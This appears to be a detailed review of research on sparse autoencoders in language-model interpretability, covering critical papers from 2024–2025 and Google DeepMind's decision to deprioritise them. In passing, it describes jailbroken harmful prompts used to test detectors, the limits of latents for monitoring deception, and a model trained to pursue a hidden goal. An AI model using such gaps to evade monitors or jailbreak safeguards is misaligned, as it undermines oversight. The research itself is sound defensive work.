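Better sparsity and reconstruction scores do not guarantee a more meaningful dictionary. Gao and colleagues gave an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct every possible set of activations perfectly by storing a separate latent for each, but it would be a lookup table with no information about how the model organizes concepts. The French contract is a milder case. Using one latent for French legal text gives a lower loss than using two, even if the model represents "French" and "legal" separately and uses them for different purposes.

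Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried a different sparsity penalty to reduce shrinkage. It improved their standard measures but made the latents harder to interpret, and they didn't know why.

Tests that put the reconstruction back into the model are closer to what matters, but the result depends heavily on the comparison. Researchers usually compared the damage done by the SAE with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

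loss recovered = 1 − (increase in loss with the SAE ÷ increase in loss with zeros)

Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, but rises to 12.0 when zeros replace its activations and to 2.18 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. The SAE has then recovered 1 − 0.18 ÷ 10 = 98.2% of the loss. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, because zeroing the activations where these SAEs are applied cripples a model. OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2%, but when Gao and colleagues compared the result with other language models instead, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

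Interpretability ratings have a different weakness. Gao and colleagues described a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" got a high automated score because it covered every case where the latent was active, even though it also covered many where it wasn't. This problem gets worse as SAEs grow and latents become more specific. Even an accurate description shows only that a person can understand the latent, not that the latent matters much to the model or that the SAE has found the concepts someone needs.

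To show that SAEs were useful, researchers needed them to beat a baseline on a downstream task that people care about regardless of interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. Of these papers, Anthropic's came closest, with a comparison on a handful of examples. Gao and colleagues left practical applications to future work, along with the question of which scores best predict success in them.

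## Critical results on sparse autoencoders, mid-2024 to February 2025

Between mid-2024 and February 2025, a series of papers tested whether SAE latents were the concepts a model uses and whether they helped with practical tasks. Several of the researchers had helped develop SAEs.

### Feature absorption, September 2024

In *A is for Absorption* (September 2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues showed that latents often have exceptions that nobody would guess from their descriptions. For example, a latent that seems to stand for words that begin with S may be inactive on some of those words.

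Chanin and colleagues' main example came from a Gemma Scope SAE on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a second latent, which responded to "short" and its variants, was active instead. To find out whether the second latent also carried information about the first letter, they gave the model prompts asking for a word's first letter and switched off latents one at a time. For "short", switching off the second latent damaged the model's answer by far the most. When they first removed the part of that latent that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They called the problem feature absorption because the specific latent had absorbed the general concept.

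Training favours absorption because it makes the code sparser. Suppose a model has two activations, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". Other S words produce (1, 0), but "short" produces (1, 1). An SAE with a separate latent for each activation gives "short" the code (1, 1), whose values add up to 2. If the second latent's direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, a single value of 1.41 reconstructs the activations equally well, and the sparsity penalty is 29% lower. The first latent then has to be off for "short" and on for every other S word. Encoder weights of (1, −1) do this, giving 1 − 1 = 0 for "short" and 1 for the rest.

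Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four invented concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general concept stopped responding whenever the more specific one was present. They proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation. They then tested hundreds of SAEs on three language models and found absorption in every one, with more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs recognized first letters as well as a linear probe.

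A latent for deception could have the same kind of gap. Someone using it to monitor a model might see it respond to every example they tried and still miss a common kind of deception that had its own latent. Anthropic's team had mostly checked whether a concept was present when its latent was active, and that test cannot reveal absorption.

However, the evidence comes from a spelling task, and nobody knew how often absorption affects concepts that matter for safety. The SAE also still contains the information, and a researcher who knew about the "short" latent could take it into account, but it is hard to know which other latents to look for.

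### Unlearning, and the positive results of 2024

When Kantamneni and colleagues wrote their paper in February 2025, they knew of only two negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. In September 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger found that SAE latents were worse than single neurons at separating different geographical facts. Farrell, Lau and Conmy published the other result a month later in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*.

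Farrell and colleagues tried to make two small Gemma models forget facts that could help someone build a biological weapon. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, to exclude lucky guesses. This left 172 questions for the first model. They then changed the values of biology latents while the model answered.

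In their detailed example, a latent for evolution and natural selection was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting it to zero made no noticeable difference, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99%. When they set the latent to about −20, the model chose one particular wrong answer with the same confidence. If the model had depended on this latent for its answer, setting it to zero should have changed the answer.

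Forcing 10 to 20 latents to negative values removed about as much hazardous knowledge from the second model as an existing method that retrains some of the weights. The SAE method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to the model's general ability to predict text.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the latents' directions mattered. They used the biology latents only to detect when to intervene, and then pushed the activations in random directions. This made unlearning much less effective in one model but no less effective in the other. In the second model, the latents may have served only to detect biology questions, and any large disturbance to the activations may have had the same effect. They concluded that SAE-based unlearning needed a large change in either SAE training or the intervention method. In March 2025, *Don't Forget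 It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* disputed this with a conditional version of the intervention.

The positive evidence was also thin. Kantamneni and colleagues list three cases from 2024 in which SAEs had helped with a practical task:

- Marks and colleagues used SAE latents to identify and remove bias from classifiers.
- Smith and Brinkmann found undesirable features in a preference model, which predicts how much people will like an answer.
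- Karvonen and colleagues stopped a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, and did so better than baselines when labelled examples were scarce.

Each study examined a single case, and some used more rigorous baselines than others. In October 2024, Anthropic also reported that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder latents slightly outperformed ordinary classifiers, again on one dataset.

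### Missing concepts and composite latents

Researchers who hoped for a complete list of a model's concepts assumed that a large enough SAE would find it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They called a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be broken into smaller ones. Their preprint dates from February 2025, but an anonymous version was under review for a conference in 2024, and some of the team posted part of the work on a forum that year.

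To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If a latent repeated information already in the smaller SAE, adding it made the reconstruction worse, because that information was then counted twice. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure" that an SAE with 768 lacked, and 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close match in the smaller one. The researchers kept finding new latents in larger SAEs, up to one with 12,288 latents.

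To find out whether latents have parts, the researchers trained a second SAE on the latents' directions instead of on the model's activations. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, GPT-4o mini read descriptions of a latent's parts and chose the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

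The sparsity penalty favours such combinations, as in the earlier example of the French contract. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE can cover them with six latents, but each object then activates two. With nine latents, one for every combination, each object activates only one. A larger SAE may therefore use its extra latents for combinations of concepts that a smaller SAE already had.

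The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so the parts this method found don't fully account for many latents. The study also covered just two language models and no SAE as large as Anthropic's. But it undermined the plan to keep training larger SAEs until the list of concepts was complete. Leask and colleagues advised researchers to try several SAE sizes and choose the one that suited their task. They were unsure whether canonical units exist.

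### Four papers in the last week of January 2025

Between 27 and 31 January 2025, three more critical studies appeared, along with a long review that listed the method's limitations.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, varying only the random starting values. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if both its encoder weights and its decoder direction closely matched its partner's. For SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared. For those trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 latents were shared.

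Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so each training run leaves out concepts that another would include. The unmatched share fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE still appeared in none of the others. A researcher who finds an interesting latent cannot assume that it reflects a basic unit of the model, because a second SAE might not contain it.

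SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more closely across runs than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs had found more than 90% overlap. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) later made the disagreement look less serious. It found that the latents that recur across runs account for most of an SAE's performance at reconstructing activations and predicting text. The other latents have little effect individually and reflect structure that every SAE detects but divides up differently.

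The second study of that week was *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Thomas Heap and three colleagues. It tested whether interpretability scores would be lower for a model with random weights. SAEs had passed a similar test in 2023 on Anthropic's one-layer model, and this study extended it to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Its first version had a blunter title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers".

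Heap and colleagues replaced a model's weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, then trained SAEs on the randomized model. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions identified the words that activated those latents. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially for larger models. The scores fell to chance only in another control, which gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

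One explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and random weights preserve much of it. A latent for a single word is easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing about that word. But most latents in random models responded to one or a few words, while those in trained models became more varied in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore said that SAEs may well find learned concepts, but that high average scores do not prove it. The test weakened much of the evidence from 2023 and 2024, which had relied on such scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later revisited whether SAEs beat random baselines.

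### AxBench: steering and detecting concepts

The third study was the largest test so far of whether SAEs were useful. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on concept detection, which means telling whether a text contains a concept, and steering, which means making a model bring the concept into its answers. The concepts, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, came from descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so an SAE supposedly had a latent for each one.

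For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 texts that expressed it, and Wu and colleagues paired these with 72 ordinary texts. Most of the rival methods learned from these 144 examples. The simplest, difference in means, subtracts the average activations on the ordinary texts from those on the concept texts. Anthropic had compared this method with its latents in May 2024. The SAE method used the latent whose description matched the concept and did not use the examples.

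The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gets 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's request, and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method therefore scores zero if it makes the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge constantly but ignore the question.

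| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to include the concept steered it more than five times as well as the SAE did. Difference in means also beat the SAE on both tasks. Anthropic's own comparison had found the opposite, but it used only a handful of examples for each concept.

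The last two rows show that bad descriptions caused most of the SAE's trouble in detection. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a latent, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledged that the automated descriptions, from the website Neuronpedia, tended to be shallow and to focus on individual words. The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. But when they chose latents this way for steering, the SAE's score fell slightly.

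The comparison was unfair in one sense, because it gave labels to other methods but not to the SAE. The main attraction of an SAE is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to label. But if someone already knew which concept they wanted, 144 easily obtained examples worked better than a dictionary that took a lot of compute to train. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later brought SAE steering scores close to those of LoRA, a light form of retraining, by using labelled data both to select latents and to describe them. In the original AxBench results, LoRA averaged 0.615, well above the SAE but below prompting.

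### The list of limitations in "Open Problems"

The fourth paper was the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose 29 authors included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Apollo Research. Sharkey and colleagues still called SAEs and their close relatives the most popular way to break a network into parts without labelled data. They then listed eight limitations:

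- **Reconstruction errors.** The errors are not purely random, so SAEs may miss some kinds of structure systematically.
- **Cost.** An SAE usually has more parameters than the layer it describes, and a full account of a model needs one for every layer.
- **Linearity.** SAEs assume that each concept is a direction in the activations, but some models also represent information in other ways.
- **Sparsity.** Absorption and composite latents show that a sparser code isn't always easier to interpret.
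- **Geometry.** SAEs treat concepts as an unordered collection, although a model may arrange related ones, such as the months of the year, in a meaningful pattern.
- **Architecture.** A model may spread a concept across several layers or attention components, where it is difficult to apply an SAE.
- **Mechanisms.** SAEs describe the numbers a network computes but not how its weights compute them.
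- **Missing concepts.** The latents may not include the concept someone needs. SAEs trained on general text, for example, usually lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat conversations had one.

More computing power or better training data might fix some of these problems, but the objections about linearity, geometry and mechanisms would apply even to a perfectly trained SAE. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that researchers still lacked a satisfactory definition of the "features" that SAEs are supposed to find. They were also unsure whether superposition was true or just a useful way of thinking.

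### Probing with SAEs: late 2024 and February 2025

The most thorough test of whether SAEs are useful began with a favourable result. In late 2024, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and their colleagues described a two-week project in a forum post. They found that probes trained on SAE latents were competitive with probes trained directly on activations on about 60 yes-or-no classification tasks. They were most excited about cases in which latents had revealed faults in datasets. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues published an expanded version, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which was much more negative.

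They had good reasons to expect SAEs to help when data was scarce or unreliable. An ordinary probe trained on such data can find a direction that fits the training examples by accident. If latents stand for real concepts, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to do this. With plenty of clean data, an ordinary probe should do better, because an SAE loses some information.

The team collected 113 classification datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a headline came from the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. For baselines, the team tuned classifiers that used the model's activations directly, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe), nearest-neighbour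 classification, decision trees and small neural networks.

They then made the task harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data.** They trained the probes on as few as two examples and at most 1,024.
- **Unbalanced classes.** The share of positive examples ranged from 5% to 95%.
- **Wrong labels.** They reversed up to half of the training labels.
- **Changed data.** They trained probes on ordinary examples of eight tasks and tested them on altered ones, such as texts translated into another language.

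When many probes are compared on many datasets, some SAE probe will come first on some dataset by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose methods without using the test results. For each dataset, they picked the baseline that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They then added the SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. If SAEs are useful, the test score should rise.

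With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes can lower the test score because the procedure chooses by validation score. Suppose a baseline scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data but 0.88 on test data. The procedure picks the SAE probe, and the test score drops by 0.02. Adding SAE probes helps only if their total gains on test data outweigh such losses.

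SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score at any level of difficulty when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, although the procedure chose them for up to 40 datasets. In the other two settings, the validation data would have been misleading, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better with wrong labels and often worse on changed data.

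A single latent for detecting the phrase "living room" failed when the text changed from English to French. In English it detected the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on the ranking measure that AxBench used for detection. On French text its score fell to 0.64 because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The description "mentions of living rooms" was accurate for English text but suggested a more general concept than the latent had captured.

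### What better baselines changed

The earlier post's most promising cases became much less convincing when the team looked harder for a simple alternative. One case involved CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that responded to ungrammatical text conflicted with many of the labels, and it often seemed to be correct. *Open Problems* had cited this latent as a useful one. To check this case, the team had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority answer differed from the official label on 25%.

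Kantamneni and colleagues then found that logistic regression also exposed many of the mislabelled sentences. The latent and the ordinary probe were about equally accurate across all the corrected labels, but the latent did considerably better on the sentences whose original labels were wrong. That counts in its favour, though a single latent is also less able than an ordinary probe to learn the mistakes in its training labels.

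In another case, the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT text. A latent that responded mainly to full stops did surprisingly well, which led the team to a flaw in the data: the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, so the flaw could have been found without an SAE. In practice the SAE made it easier, because Neuronpedia already had descriptions and examples for its latents.

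The choice of baseline mattered most clearly when probes could use a whole text. In the main experiments, which used only activations at the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on just 2.2% of datasets. When the team used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, SAE probes won on 19.6%. This resembled Anthropic's favourable result from October 2024. Anthropic had compared its SAE classifier with one that used each activation's highest value across the text, but that is a weak baseline because a single activation rarely has a clear meaning.

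Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline, a probe that gave each token an attention weight and so could learn which parts of a text mattered. With this probe among the baselines, SAE probes won on only 8.7% of datasets. More than half of the SAE probes' apparent advantage had come from reading the whole text while the baseline they were compared with read only the last token.

The team also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs seemed to make slightly better probes, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than a year of improvements in reconstruction and sparsity had therefore brought little measurable benefit on this task.

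A defender of SAEs could reply that probing is the wrong test, because a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, whereas an SAE is supposed to help when nobody knows what to look for. Even a perfect SAE might lose to an ordinary probe if the concept were a mixture of many things the model represents. The main comparisons also used only one layer of each model, which may have favoured the baselines, since they can combine many weak signals when that layer does not represent a concept clearly. Kantamneni and colleagues accepted that probing was only a proxy for usefulness and did not present their results as a case against SAEs in general. But they had hoped SAEs would do well, and had chosen settings in which they expected them to.

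The team added a notice to the old post in which they said the results were now much more negative. Kantamneni and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of their paper at the ICML conference in July 2025, five months after the preprint.

### What specialists thought by February 2025

Most of the critics had helped build the method. Lee Sharkey co-wrote one of the first SAE papers in 2023, then co-wrote the study by Leask and colleagues and led the work on *Open Problems*. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda helped produce Gemma Scope in August 2024 and co-wrote the probing paper six months later. Arthur Conmy worked on both Gemma Scope and the unlearning study. These researchers had invested heavily in SAEs, so their willingness to publish unfavourable results is better evidence of a change in belief than criticism from outsiders would be.

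Researchers also came to expect less of SAEs. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues hoped for a complete list of a model's features. By early 2025, Paulo and Belrose described an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues gave similar advice.

Few of these researchers had given up on SAEs, though. Most of the papers proposed improvements or further tests, and *Open Problems* noted that individual authors might disagree with parts of it. The documents show a change among perhaps a few dozen specialists, and provide little evidence about the many others who were using SAEs by then.

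The first published evidence against the main claims appeared in about September 2024, a year after the claims. Some of the problems were already visible in Anthropic's 2023 paper, which described latents splitting into narrower ones in larger SAEs. By February 2025, no major group had announced that it was cutting back its SAE work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind were testing SAEs on detecting harmful requests, and published the results in March.

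## Google DeepMind's March 2025 announcement and the first replies

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025) on 26 March 2025, a month after Kantamneni and colleagues released their probing study. The forum post described an experiment and announced that the team, which had released the Gemma Scope SAEs in August 2024, would put less effort into SAEs.

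The team had invested heavily in SAEs without a ground truth to check them against. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. The team therefore looked for a downstream task that had objective scores, mattered to other people and seemed likely to favour SAEs.

### Detecting harmful requests in disguise

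The Google DeepMind researchers chose to detect whether a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. The correct label depended only on the request, so a harmful prompt counted as harmful even if it contained a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) and the model had complied.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts, such as an instruction to play a character in a television show. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless by changing the task, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A probe that reacted only to alarming words would get these wrong.

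The out-of-distribution test used collections of prompts and disguises that were absent from training. These included two jailbreaks and two innocent requests, one to repeat a text in capital letters and one to list synonyms for its key words. Some of the harmless prompts look toxic, so chatbots often refuse them by mistake. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

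All the probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The baseline was a dense linear probe, which could use every activation in the layer. The SAE probes could use only one or a few latents.

The team expected the SAE probes to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe can use many weak signals that separate the training examples but have nothing to do with harm. Smith and colleagues thought that a probe restricted to a few latents, for concepts such as danger or violence, would be more likely to rely on what makes a request harmful. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for telling harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, whereas all the harmful examples were instructions. A probe that took question marks as evidence that a prompt was harmless would do well on the training and validation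 data but fail on a harmful question.

### What the probes could and could not detect

The dense probe did better than the probes on latents on out-of-distribution prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. On a ranking score where guessing gets 0.5, the dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. Probes on a single latent were much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on five latents closed most of the gap, and probes on about 20 fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind. But these probes did noticeably worse on the out-of-distribution prompts.

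Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on ordinary text instead of conversations. They trained new SAEs on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones by briefly continuing their training on it. Both approaches helped about equally. Fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the dense probe, and the best single latent sometimes performed nearly as well as the probe. Adding harmful prompts like those in the experiment to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference.

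The team also tested whether the SAEs were losing relevant information by training linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which combines all its latents. On familiar kinds of prompt, these probes scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations, but on out-of-distribution prompts they scored 0.048 lower. With the fine-tuned SAE, the losses were 0.0024 and 0.039. Using more latents could not fully solve the problem, because even all the latents together lacked some of the information useful on out-of-distribution prompts.

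The comparison had two weaknesses. The dense probe scored 0.999, so this dataset could not have revealed an advantage for SAE probes. The dense probe had also benefited from the SAEs, because the team had used SAE latents to find and remove misleading differences, such as the question marks, before the final comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this help but thought they could have found the same flaws by simpler means, as Kantamneni and colleagues had.

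They were also unsure why the SAE probes had failed, and considered four explanations:

- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. In that case even a perfect SAE would do badly with a few latents.
- The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely.
- Some of the relevant concepts may have been missing from the dictionary.
- The latents may represent misleading clues just as clearly as real signs of harm, so limiting a probe to a few latents would not steer it towards the real signs.

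Better training might fix imprecise or missing concepts, and a researcher could remove misleading latents by hand. The problem is more basic if harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts, because people want to detect harmful intent however the model represents it. The team guessed that several of these explanations were partly true, and said they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task.

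### What the team announced

Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs. They would keep using SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour and finding flaws in datasets. They planned to work instead on comparing different versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. They said they might return to SAEs if they found a promising direction or if others solved some of the main problems.

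The team called its own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It gave equal attention to problems such as absorption and to parallel studies in which SAEs had failed to beat simpler methods at probing, unlearning and steering. The few successes against proper baselines mostly involved narrow or artificial tasks. No single failure proved much, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. But the team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, uses for them should have been easier to find.

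The DeepMind researchers also thought that close relatives of SAEs, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform the field soon and might never do so. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, though they did not think everyone should stop working on them. They recommended less work on improving sparsity and reconstruction scores, and more on finding out why SAEs failed at practical tasks. They were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, a modified design that seemed to reduce absorption substantially.

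In the same post, Smith and colleagues also presented new technical work on SAEs, including a criticism of the usual way of averaging interpretability scores. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents, of which 990 each stand for a rare pair of words and are active on one token in 10,000, while the other 10 have no clear meaning and are active on half of all tokens. In a random sample of latents, about 99% would be rated interpretable. But on an average token, about five of the latents with no clear meaning are active and only 0.1 of the others, so about 98% of the activity is uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues recommended weighting each latent's score by how often it is active. Many of the favourable ratings from 2023 and 2024 came from random samples that weighted every latent equally.

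The team had also designed a training penalty that removed most of the very active latents. When a commenter asked whether this might just break up meaningful latents, a team member agreed that it could, and said the team would probably have checked further "if we were continuing with SAE work" but had decided to publish the idea as it was. This reply is better evidence of a real shift in effort than the announcement alone, because the team was leaving a project unfinished.

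The post was the first public change of course on SAEs by a major group. It came eighteen months after the September 2023 papers that made the case for SAEs, and about six months after the first published evidence against them. At least one member of the team had changed his work earlier. Arthur Conmy said in the discussion of the post that he had done little research on the inner mechanisms of models since the project's first experiments, and had moved to evaluations and other work on model internals.

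### How the news changed as it spread

The most misleading summary appeared in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay by Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In the newsletter version, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind was deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability", the study of the mechanisms inside a network. That was wrong, since most of the team's new plans were also interpretability research. In the version on the AI Frontiers website, they correctly wrote that the team was deprioritising sparse autoencoders. Both versions are dated 15 May 2025, and it is unclear which wording came first.

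Hendrycks and Hiscott cited the announcement among several examples in arguing against the whole field, whose returns they called "roughly nonexistent". They correctly reported that SAEs had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, but did not mention that the baseline was a linear probe, which also reads a model's activations. The result therefore supports their preferred alternative, representation engineering, at least as much as it undermines research on model internals in general. Representation engineering studies patterns of activity across many neurons, and Hendrycks had a stake in it because he had helped develop it.

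People on AI safety forums repeated the news in brief. *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability* cited it as an example of interpretability being harder than people expect. Its author recalled that about a year earlier many people had seen SAEs as "the solution", and added that changes of direction are normal but there may not be time for many of them if powerful AI arrives soon. Another post, *SAE vs. RepE*, reported the news by quoting Hendrycks's essay. Both posts left out the team's statement that its own experiment would not have justified the change, and neither mentioned that the team still used SAEs, so a reader could easily have thought the team had rejected SAEs because of one failed test.

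### Objections to the choice of task

Other researchers began arguing with the team on X almost immediately. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, copied the exchange into the forum comments. The earliest objection in the exchange came from Tom McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company. He was unsure what counted as "fundamental SAE research" and preferred to talk about "interpreter models", because he cared about the goal rather than the particular method. He was interested in learning without labels because he saw it as the only way to discover something new about a model.

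Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that people had originally hoped SAEs would discover things nobody had thought to look for, represent those things precisely, and eventually break a model down completely into concepts. He still thought discovery looked promising, but saw it as a more modest achievement than the other two, which the team had tried to test.

Marks disagreed that the experiment tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe on a few of its latents might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That is an interesting question, but a negative answer doesn't show that the SAE's concepts are wrong. He had been disappointed by the practical tasks interpretability researchers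 chose, because he thought many gave interpretability little chance of an advantage.

Nanda accepted that better tasks were needed and asked for suggestions. But he thought the size of the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe still mattered. He would have been satisfied with a small gap, but a large one suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts. He also said that members of his team disagreed about how much this one experiment should change their minds.

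Another commenter made a related objection. Suppose a model's own concept of harmful intent, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent", closely but imperfectly matches the human definition behind the labels. A linear probe trained on the labels will learn the human definition, while an SAE might correctly find the model's concept and lose points wherever the two differ. Someone who wants to understand the model should care about the model's concept, because that is what influences its behaviour. The commenter suggested that predicting what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse a request, would be a fairer test.

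This objection limits what the experiment shows about whether latents are faithful to the model. It is a weaker defense of SAEs as a practical tool, because someone who wants to catch harmful requests needs the human definition. The DeepMind team chose the task to test whether SAEs were useful, and the result is still valid for that purpose. The reconstruction test also suggests that the mismatch in definitions was not the whole problem, because the SAE had lost information that a linear probe could use.

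### Marks's two conclusions from a strong baseline

Marks also argued that people were drawing the wrong lesson when a simple method matched or beat an SAE. Such a result can weaken confidence in SAEs, because it shows that a seemingly impressive success was easy. It can also weaken confidence in interpretability as a whole, because one fewer task seems to require it. The weight each conclusion deserves depends on the simple method.

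In one of Marks's examples, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams of researchers to discover it. SAEs had helped, but searching the training data by meaning later proved a good alternative. This search does not look inside the model, so Marks counted its success almost entirely against the need for interpretability. When linear probes expose flaws in a dataset as well as SAEs do, however, the result mostly shifts credit from SAEs to another interpretability method.

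The DeepMind experiment used the linear probe only as a classifier, and nobody tried to learn anything from the direction it had found, so Marks did not count the probe as an interpretability method. He thought the result should lower confidence in interpretability generally at least as much as in SAEs. Conmy wrote that he had become less confident in the field as a whole. He also thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort researchers had put into them, even counting the work Anthropic published that day.

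Marks's main example in favour of SAEs was a bias-removal study he had co-written in 2024. The task was to identify people's professions from short biographies, using training data in which gender and profession were correlated. A person looked through the latents a classifier relied on and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. This improved the classifier without labelled examples that separated gender from profession, which an ordinary probe would have needed. But Marks acknowledged that deleting words such as "she" from the biographies also worked well, so the task had been easier than it seemed. He still thought SAEs could help where nobody can collect data that separates two explanations, such as whether a model is giving the answer it represents as correct or the answer it predicts a person would believe. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if researchers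 put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

The two sides ended up agreeing on more than their first messages suggested. One commenter compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which group data without labels. The commenter said such methods are useful for a first look but sometimes divide things oddly, and that a method with labels usually works better once someone knows what to look for. Marks agreed and said he had always seen SAEs that way, citing his April 2024 argument that even a vague understanding of a model might be enough for useful safety work. He accepted that many others had hoped SAEs would lead to a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, and said they "probably do have a big update to make". The same evidence can therefore justify a larger change of mind in some researchers than in others, depending on what they expected.

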